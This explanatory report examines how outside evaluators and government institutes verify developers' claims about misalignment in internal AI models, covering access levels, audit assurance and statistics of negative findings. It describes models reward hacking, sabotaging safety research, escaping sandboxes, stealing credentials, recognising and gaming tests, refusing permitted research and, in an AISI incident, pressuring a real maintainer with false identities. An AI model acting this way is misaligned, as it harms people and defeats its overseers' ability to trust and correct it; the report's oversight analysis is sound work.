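# Trusted third-party access for verifying claims about internal AI models

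## Why some findings of misalignment cannot be published in full

Trusted third-party access allows an outside body to examine an AI company's confidential models, or its records of training and testing them, and report to people who cannot see that material. This intermediary may be a government institute, a non-profit that tests models (an evaluator) or a secure research facility. Much of the interest in the arrangement comes from misalignment claims, which are claims about whether a model pursues ends its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its users, sabotaging work or exceeding its authority. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, make many of these claims about their own products, and much of the evidence stays inside the company.

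That evidence comes from the way a developer makes a model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The model first learns to predict text. Later it goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training environment is one such task together with its instructions, the files and tools the model can access, and the grader that awards the score. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The public can eventually use one of them, usually behind filters that screen requests and answers. The rest are internal models, which nobody outside the company can use in that form.

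Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The public has only the company's account of what those three days of training produced.

Findings of misalignment are far easier to check when researchers release everything. Outsiders can download the weights, put the same questions to the model and count the bad answers. With the transcripts and scoring code, they can see whether the original team counted fairly. With the data and training code, they can also retrain the model, or change one part of the training and see whether the result holds. If researchers withhold the weights, the data or the code, some of these checks become impossible.

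### A finding made on private material

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether a model that learns to reward hack also becomes worse in other ways. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests can write one that exits before any test runs, and a grader that doesn't check for this records a pass. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

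The Anthropic team first taught the model about the hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents (invented articles and posts that describe them) or by putting hints in its instructions. It then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real production training that were vulnerable to these hacks. Once the model had learned to cheat, the team tested it for behavior unrelated to the coding tasks, such as cooperating with malicious actors, framing a colleague or disrupting a system built to monitor it. Misalignment rose across the tests. When given the code of a safety research project to work on, the model tried to sabotage it in 12% of trials. The team also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked almost every time, but broad misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

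Anthropic published the method, the prompts and the test scenarios. It withheld the weights, the production environments and the details of the surrounding training process. Outsiders could therefore repeat the method, but only with a different model, different environments and a different training process.

### What happened when others tried it

A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made the first open attempt, using four open-weight models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to hack consistently, but the broader misalignment was patchy. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), a summary of the institute's work by Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov, reports average misalignment rates of about 4 to 12% in the best cases, with large differences between training runs and most of the effect in two of the tests. The institute's team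 also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success. They took 103 coding problems, altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass, and trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the problems. Models that learned to hack were doing so nearly 100% of the time by the end, and became clearly more misaligned than models that did not. Inoculation prompting reduced their misalignment to about the level of models that had never hacked. The paper thus reproduced both halves of Anthropic's finding outside Anthropic, though on one model and in one environment. Because they had built the whole set-up themselves, Jose and Stastny could also test whether synthetic documents presenting hacking as acceptable would protect a model in advance. Models trained on these documents described hacking favorably when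 asked, but came out of RL more misaligned than models without the documents.

Yudelson and Ivanov got the opposite result with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Their models discovered the hacks during RL, without documents or hints. After training, the models often cheated, even in unfamiliar environments, yet they scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's paper, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed before the training as well. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that hacking was evil, which made almost no difference.

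They considered several explanations. These models may not be prone to the effect, although both become broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples. The synthetic documents may matter, by teaching a model that "reward hacking" is a single trait associated with bad character. Their environments may have been too varied or too confined to software engineering, or the training too short. The obvious way to choose between these explanations would be to train an open model in Anthropic's environments and a Claude model in the open ones, but outsiders can't do either.

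Narrower parts of the finding have been easier for others to study. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, released a small arithmetic testbed in which hacking spreads beyond the tasks that taught it, even when only 1% of the earlier training examples contain cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller GPT-OSS model on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, and its hacking rate on one held-out set of tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Those environments are not public, but Yudelson and Ivanov share the code on request, which was enough for a second team to build on them. Sharing on request can therefore be an alternative when a developer presents the choice as full release or none.

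The published attempts may also make the effect look stronger than it is. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post described several private attempts that failed before Anthropic's paper appeared and so were never published. This is hearsay, but failed experiments often go unpublished.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's follow-up to its 2025 paper, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It seemed well behaved when there was no apparent grader, and the team found no evidence of research sabotage, which had been one of the more alarming results of the 2025 paper. Both experiments came from Anthropic, and MacDiarmid worked on both, but for now only Anthropic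 has the material to explain why their results differ.

### Why developers hold the material back

The risks Anthropic says it guards against include theft of intellectual property, theft of model weights, and the misuse of AI models, its own or other companies', to attack its systems. It has also cut back standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic lists these risks as security concerns and does not give them as reasons for withholding research. They are still the natural reasons to withhold it, though they apply more to some of the material a developer keeps than to the rest.

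The case for withholding is strongest for model weights. They are the developer's product, they cannot be recalled once they are out, and anyone who has them can run the model without the public version's filters. Protecting customer data is at most a minor reason to withhold them. A checkpoint like Hacker-Opus poses a clear risk of misuse because it also gave advice on building biological weapons when doing so seemed likely to satisfy a grader.

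The main reason not to publish training environments is commercial, since a competitor could immediately train on them. Publishing a coding exercise with a faulty test carries little risk of misuse, though the risk is greater for an environment that contains working cyberattacks. Even defective environments can keep their commercial value, because developers can fix and reuse them. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for defects and put them back into use only after fixing them. Publishing the faulty version of such an environment would reveal most of the current version.

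Transcripts from artificial test scenarios contain no customer data, so a developer could often release them after cutting dangerous instructions. Transcripts of real use contain other people's code and correspondence, which the developer is not free to release. A transcript may also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which developers often hide, partly because rivals could train on it.

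None of the four reasons is a strong objection to publishing a percentage. This helps explain why these findings are usually published as rates and a few chosen excerpts, without the records behind them. Readers cannot tell whether a missing transcript was dangerous, confidential or merely embarrassing.

### Five claims that need different proof

How much the missing material matters depends on what the developer is claiming.

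If a finding is only that a behaviour occurred, one authentic transcript can verify it, provided someone can confirm that it came from the stated model and that nobody edited it. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader wants, and a few genuine examples per model would establish this. Findings that depend on what the model believed are harder to verify. Claude models broke into real computer systems three times during tests, after being told that they had no internet access. A month after disclosing this, Anthropic had still not determined how far the models had realised that the internet was real. To find out, it was rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and inspecting their internal states, which requires the weights as well as the logs.

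To assess a rate, the reader also needs to know how many trials there were, who chose them and what rule was used to classify an answer as misaligned. Results can vary between training runs too. Jose and Stastny used the same training recipe five times and got hacking models whose misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A figure from a single run may therefore be a poor guide to another model trained the same way.

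For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran their attack simulations on the checkpoint from which Hacker-Opus was trained, and it never launched an unauthorised attack. This is good evidence that training on hackable environments can produce the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that such training caused the real break-ins of summer 2026, which involved other models with different training histories. The team therefore calls reward hacking only a plausible risk factor. Establishing what caused the break-ins would require the training records of the models involved.

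When a developer says it looked for a problem and did not find one, the value of that claim depends entirely on the search. The makers of Hacker-Opus report that the model is very hard to recognise as misaligned from ordinary behavioural tests, although it joined in every one of their simulated attacks. A developer that had run only the ordinary tests could honestly have reported that it found little wrong. To judge a negative result, an outsider has to know which tests the developer ran, whether those tests would have caught a model known to be misaligned, and whether the developer's own model could tell that it was being tested.

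The last claim, that the resulting risk is low, is a conclusion drawn from evidence rather than a measurement. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) bases its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 on capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data and past experience with the model. It extends that conclusion to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Such a report could be accurate in every observation and still reach the wrong conclusion if the tests missed the dangerous situation or a safeguard works less well than assumed.

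### Three ways to check

The work needed to verify the five claims differs a good deal. A verifier can rerun the same analysis by taking the developer's transcripts and scoring code and counting again. This catches miscounting, selection of flattering results and an overly lenient judge, but not a badly designed test, because the second count uses the same test.

Repeating the experiment means training or testing a model again and collecting new results. It is the best check on a claim about causes, and a search with new methods is the best check on a negative finding. The open replications of Anthropic's paper repeat the experiment with substitute models and environments, so a failure to reproduce the effect could mean either that the original result was fragile or that the substitute lacked something that mattered. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the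 Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model that Anthropic had trained to hide an objective from teams of auditors, and released it with its datasets. Anyone can now practise auditing on this very close copy, but nothing they find there confirms what the auditors reported about the original.

Anyone reviewing a developer's argument that risk is low has to check whether evidence supports each premise, whether the conclusion follows, and what the developer left out. A critic can do part of this from the published text. But the premises usually rest on private tests and monitoring records, and without those the critic can only judge whether the reasoning would hold if the stated facts were true.

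Using the real material, an intermediary could in principle count the transcripts again, put its own questions to the checkpoint or, with enough access and computing power, repeat part of the training in the original environments. The alternatives are evidence transparency, which means publishing enough for readers to judge the matter themselves, and research enclaves, where approved outsiders work on confidential material and take out only checked results. Readers of an intermediary's report still cannot see the material, so they rely on the intermediary's word instead of the developer's. The question is when that is an adequate substitute for public release.

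## What a reader can conclude from an intermediary's report

An intermediary's report can support a conclusion about a private model only if the intermediary had the access, time and methods to find the truth, and readers have reason to believe that it reported what it found. Either condition can fail on its own. A capable and honest evaluator that spends a week sending questions to a model may miss a problem that is obvious in the training logs. Another evaluator may find the problem in those logs but have no right to publish it.

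Good access does not guarantee a true answer, because a model may behave differently in real use than in a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model will behave in any other setting. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the difficulty grows as evaluators move from a single model to several agents working together, since each step adds new sources of variation.

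Even a skilled intermediary can report unreliably if it depends on the company it assesses for business. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans. If someone at one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor.

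AI developers also choose most of their own evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 arrangements with four outside assessors. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and can choose which employees they speak to. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. A developer may never use such powers to hide anything, but readers who see no bad news cannot conclude that there was none.

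### What different kinds of access reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. The paper is about tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but most of its scheme also applies to misalignment claims.

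With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads the answers. This can still be much more access than the public gets. Charnock and colleagues count access to earlier checkpoints, the raw chain of thought, and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests as black-box access. The evaluator may also be able to switch off the filters on requests and answers. However, an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) looks normal until somebody happens to type the trigger.

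Grey-box access lets the evaluator see part of the model's workings, including log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. Suppose that at some point in a task the next word determines whether the model reports an error or hides it. If the model hides the error once in a thousand runs, an evaluator might have to run the task thousands of times to see this happen, but the log-probabilities show the chance directly. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model by training it further on the evaluator's own data. This can bring out behaviour that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove.

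With white-box access, the evaluator can read and alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model with its own loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. It can then look for internal signs that the model is lying or recognises a test, even when the text shows no sign of either. The developer does not have to hand over a copy of the weights, because evaluators can work on its premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

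In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. The blogger Zvi has since reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire, a company that specialises in analysing models' internals, will do this kind of work at OpenAI.

Information about the model covers its training data, the way the developer deploys it, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards, and a developer can disclose each in more or less detail. For test results, the least detailed disclosure is a yes-or-no answer to a question. OpenAI, for instance, once formally assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A developer could go further and describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or it could hand over the full reports and transcripts. An evaluator would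 need the full reports and transcripts to recount a misalignment rate. The scheme's entry for training data covers the composition and preparation of datasets but does not list reinforcement learning environments or their graders, which matter most to a claim that training caused a model to misbehave.

How much a reader can conclude also depends on how long the evaluator had. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. But if an evaluation runs longer, the developer may change the model before release, and the evaluator will have tested a different version from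 the one released.

More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator with a complete description of the training data may still miss a backdoor that it could have found by examining activations. An evaluator given five days to read thousands of pages of documents will not use most of them. Readers of a report that describes "deep access" therefore cannot fully judge what the evaluator could have found unless the report also includes how long the evaluator had and what records it saw.

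Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details such as the model's size. An evaluator that works for several developers may also carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues still think developers could offer grey-box access and substantial information today, with protections such as confidentiality agreements and access through an interface.

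### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, based on how much confidence a reader can place in the result. Several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so the proposal partly describes what the field itself would like to be able to do.

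| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, with some private information | Dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company states |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months at least; grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; results chosen to look good; differences between policy and practice | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
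| High (AAL-3) | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Very little, though entirely new ways of cheating remain possible |

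The last column matters most to someone who cannot see the evidence. Auditors working at limited or moderate assurance can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company that tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out significant deception only at very high assurance, which they do not think is feasible yet.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at limited assurance, $1 million or more at moderate assurance, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026 they described limited assurance as the peak of current practice. At least one evaluator has since had deeper access. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal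 to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the model architecture.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of what they call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. An auditor may examine the public version of a model while the company's engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. The auditor may also test the right model with the wrong settings, or before the company connects it to new tools. A model that behaves well in conversation may still do harm as part of a larger system that runs for hours and takes many actions. These errors are a particular risk with internal models, because the version an auditor can most easily get is usually the public one.

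### Which level suits which claim

Brundage and colleagues' account of what auditors do at each level suggests some ways to match the levels to different kinds of misalignment claim, though they do not do this themselves.

Limited assurance is enough to establish that a behaviour occurred if the evaluator runs the model itself and keeps the transcript. If the behaviour occurred during training or inside the company, the evaluator needs the company's logs. It gets samples of these only at moderate assurance, and a sample may not include the incident. Moderate assurance is much better suited to checking a claim about how often a behaviour occurs. The evaluator reruns some of the developer's tests to check that the developer ran them as described, and it can catch a developer that reported only its most flattering results.

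Verifying claims about causes requires more access. In July 2026, METR said that independent researchers investigating why AI agents misbehaved would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, The Decoder reports. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and training data. Of the levels Brundage and colleagues describe, high assurance comes closest, since it includes white-box access and the training data. But the auditors' methods they list at that level do not include repeating a training run with one element changed, which would be the most direct test of a cause.

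The broader a negative finding is, the more assurance it needs. An auditor with limited assurance can report that its own tests found nothing in one system. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, is to make a much broader assessment at OpenAI. According to Zvi, one of its four questions is whether models have ever attempted subversion during internal use. To answer it, Apollo would need records covering every relevant model and evidence that the monitoring would have flagged an attempt. More tests of a current model would not be enough, because the question is about what earlier models did.

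A claim that overall risk is low usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Auditors check most or all aspects of a safety case at moderate assurance, and all of its material aspects at high assurance. Which level is adequate depends partly on how much the reader trusts the developer. A reader who thinks the developer is honest but makes mistakes can reasonably rely on moderate assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that, when the stakes are very high, even high assurance would not satisfy a reader who expects the developer to deceive whenever it can.

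### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers, which do not describe any real evaluator, to show how the chance of finding a problem combines with the chance of reporting it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem. An evaluator with deep access would find such a problem 60% of the time, would publish what it found 90% of the time, and never raises a false alarm. The reader sees a clean report whether the evaluator finds nothing or finds a problem and does not publish it.

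Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have a serious problem. The evaluator would find the problem in 120 of them and publish its findings on 108. The other 92 models with a problem would get clean reports, as would all 800 sound models. So 92 of the 892 clean reports would be for models with a serious problem, which means a clean report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of such a problem from 20% to about 10%.

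Suppose instead that the evaluator has shallower access and less freedom to publish, so it finds 30% of serious problems and publishes half of its findings. It exposes only 30 of the 200 bad models. The other 170 are among the 970 models with clean reports, so a model with a clean report still has about a 17.5% chance of being bad, only slightly below the original 20%.

In general, if *p* is the reader's starting estimate, *d* the chance of detecting a real problem and *r* the chance of reporting it, the estimate after a clean report is:

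*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*)

What a reader can conclude depends only on the product of the detection rate and the publication rate. An evaluator that finds 60% of problems and publishes half of its findings is therefore as informative as one that finds 30% and publishes them all. In either case, if no problem is reported, the chance that one exists is about 15%. Even if an evaluator found every problem but published only half of them, that chance would be 11%.

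The starting estimate also matters. A reader who began at 50% would still be at about 32% after a clean report from the better evaluator. A second clean report from an equally good evaluator would take the original reader from 10% to 5%, but only if the two evaluators' failures were independent. Evaluators that run similar tests on the same version of the model will tend to miss the same problems.

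Assuming no false alarms favours evaluators who report problems, because it treats every published finding as correct. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a UK AISI report that criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own ends. The institute found that many of these tests rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions, which would show whether the model does the same thing when it has no reason to scheme. If the better evaluator wrongly reported a problem in 5% of sound models, there would be 40 false findings alongside the 108 true ones, and a published finding would be right only 73% of the time. The estimate after a clean report would rise only from 10% to 11%.

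Nobody knows the values of *d* and *r*. Developers and researchers could estimate the chance of detection by giving evaluators deliberately misaligned models and counting how many the evaluators catch. Anthropic's hidden-objective model and its open copy would work for this, although a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. The chance of reporting depends largely on the evaluator's agreement with the developer, so a reader who has not seen the terms can only guess at it.

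### When a behaviour never appears

Evaluators often run a test many times and report that the bad behaviour never occurred. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so statisticians call 0.99% a 95% upper limit. Three divided by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

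A limit of 1% can still be too high to reassure a reader. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could misbehave almost 10,000 times a day without contradicting the result. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without an incident.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would notice the behaviour, that the runs are independent, and that the test resembles the situation of interest. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines the last two assumptions. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests and never misbehaves when it does. Only 60 of the 300 runs then provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. The evaluator doesn't know which 60 they are. If the model recognises every test, the results put no limit on how often it misbehaves in real use. Running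 more tests does not solve this, because the model will probably recognise them by the same cues.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives some evidence that reasoning about being in a test makes a model less likely to take covert actions. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took such actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation. But it concerns one older model, and the size of the effect may be quite different in others.

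Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested would miss many runs in which it recognises the test without saying so. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model wrote about being tested in 0.8% of cases, while its activations suggested the same recognition in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition in two models, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need the same tools. As an evaluator, it has an interest in getting more access, but its o3 experiment would have been impossible with black-box access alone.

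A model may behave worse when it recognises a test. Hacker-Opus, for example, misbehaved to please a grader, so a model like it could misbehave more often in tests than in real use. In general, the rate of misbehaviour in tests may be higher or lower than the rate in real use, by an unknown amount.

### Publishing evidence or certifying claims

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to ask evaluators to certify much. Cotra, who works at METR but writes here in a personal capacity, argues that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on published alignment tests may have learned in training to game them. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators spend less time checking developers' claims and more time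 producing new evidence, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them.

She wants evaluators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would not have to accept their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra gives three benefits. Companies would learn in detail what their competitors do about safety, which they rarely can now because sharing such information privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Finally, other researchers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a thorough investigation and a superficial one look much the same, and a developer can easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

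On the other hand, some evidence should arguably stay private even if the public would learn from it. A transcript may contain a working cyberattack, a weakness in a safeguard or information about a dangerous pathogen. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because developers may later train models on them, deliberately or not. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the evidence needs expert interpretation, so most readers would have to rely on someone's judgement even if they could see all of it. Financial auditing already works in roughly this way. Accountants examine confidential records and publish an opinion.

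Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and that investigation is a useful test of her position. The team published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra says that a careful reader's interpretation of the report should be about as good as her own, which seems fair for the evidence in the report. But the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. As Mother Jones notes, they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Without the prompts, the code or the original material, a reader cannot check what the agents missed. Evidence transparency therefore helps a reader interpret a finding more than it helps them judge whether the search was complete.

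Expecting publication could also make searches worse, because a developer may show less to an evaluator that it thinks will publish most of what it sees. In the worked example, a higher chance of reporting could come with a lower chance of detection, and the reader might gain nothing. This objection is speculative, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic counts somewhat against it, since METR has unusually deep access and can publish its findings without Anthropic having a veto.

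A more basic weakness of relying on expert judgement is that readers need a reason to trust the experts. A licence is not enough, since the credit-rating agencies had government certification. The possibility of harm also justifies less secrecy than people sometimes claim. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* criticises the US government's reported decision in August 2026 not to publish its framework for voluntary testing of AI models. The piece accepts that the government should withhold details that would help an attacker, but objects to keeping secret which companies the framework covers and what criteria the testers use, neither of which would.

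A report can withhold dangerous details without asking readers to trust a single organisation. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. At high assurance, Brundage and colleagues would have an oversight body read the full report and inspect the audit itself. This body could judge whether the evaluator did good work, which is the last of Cotra's benefits. It would do little to provide the other two, because competing developers and outside scientists would still not see the evidence.

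For most misalignment findings, only a small part of the evidence is dangerous. An evaluator can usually publish the number of runs, the rule for classifying answers and the terms of its access without helping an attacker, and readers need these facts most when judging a clean report. Cotra's approach is better for these findings. Readers have to rely more on expert judgement when the misaligned act is itself dangerous, as with Hacker-Opus's advice on biological weapons, because publishing the transcript that proves the finding would also spread the advice. The argument that publication would harm the public does not cover trade secrets, so an evaluator that redacts them should not present the redaction as a safety measure.

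## Government institutes' tests of unreleased models

Two government institutes, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly test AI models before the public can use them. Developers do not pay the institutes for good results, so the institutes have less reason than a credit-rating agency to please the companies they assess. However, both rely on voluntary agreements and cannot force a developer to hand over a model.

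### How the institutes get access

The agreements date from 2024, when the UK and US institutes were both called the AI Safety Institute. In April they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI's *Blog*. In June the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the US institute. In August the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

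CAISI now has agreements with five developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson confirmed the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were still in effect.

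UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, signed in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft, announced on the same day that CAISI announced its own. It still had early access at the end of 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test the institute published that December of how well two OpenAI models could break into a well-defended simulated network. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

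Developers often give the institutes a less restricted model than customers get. CAISI frequently receives models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test them in classified settings with experts from across government. UK AISI can switch off the filters that block hacking, and it had access to the full chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. Charnock and colleagues would still count this as black-box access. UK AISI has also tried to defeat the internal monitors developers use on their own AI systems, which tests a safeguard more directly than reading the developer's description of it.

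NIST did not announce a minimum testing period or say who decides what becomes public. A developer may summarise an institute's results in its system card, the document it publishes with a new model, or the institute may publish its own report. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models that NIST did not name. If CAISI has published nothing about a model, readers cannot tell whether it found no problem, kept a problem private or never tested the model.

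CAISI also concentrates on security and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports, for example, that CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. This was a useful finding about the product's security, but it was not evidence that the model pursued its own goals. Most of what the two institutes have published about misalignment comes from UK AISI.

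### Whether Claude would sabotage safety research

In November 2025, UK AISI published alignment tests of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Such tests measure whether a model would do something given the opportunity. AISI explained that they are harder to design than capability tests, which measure whether a model can do it.

The institute had each model work on safety research as a coding assistant in a simulated AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports results for four models, with no confirmed case of sabotage. According to AI Tech Connect, the fourth model was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the test had 270 scenarios using eight real research codebases.

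This negative finding covers only one kind of misbehaviour. If a model went through all 270 scenarios once without sabotaging any, its true sabotage rate in such scenarios could still be about 1%. The institute also discovered that Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research, citing concerns about its direction and scope or about taking part in their own training. Refusals are visible, but like sabotage they can hold up safety research. They also weaken the negative finding, because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it.

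Outsiders can run similar scenarios on the released models, but not on the version of Opus 4.5 that the institute tested. Running the same scenarios on the reward-hacking model from Anthropic's 2025 paper, which did attempt such sabotage, would be a good check on the method, but the institute would need Anthropic's help.

### Agents that targeted real people

UK AISI found evidence of misalignment while testing models' hacking ability. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. On 21 July 2026, the institute reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests by doing something prohibited or out of scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

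A week later the institute discovered a more serious problem in a comparison of two ranges, which used seven models and 122 runs. It had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

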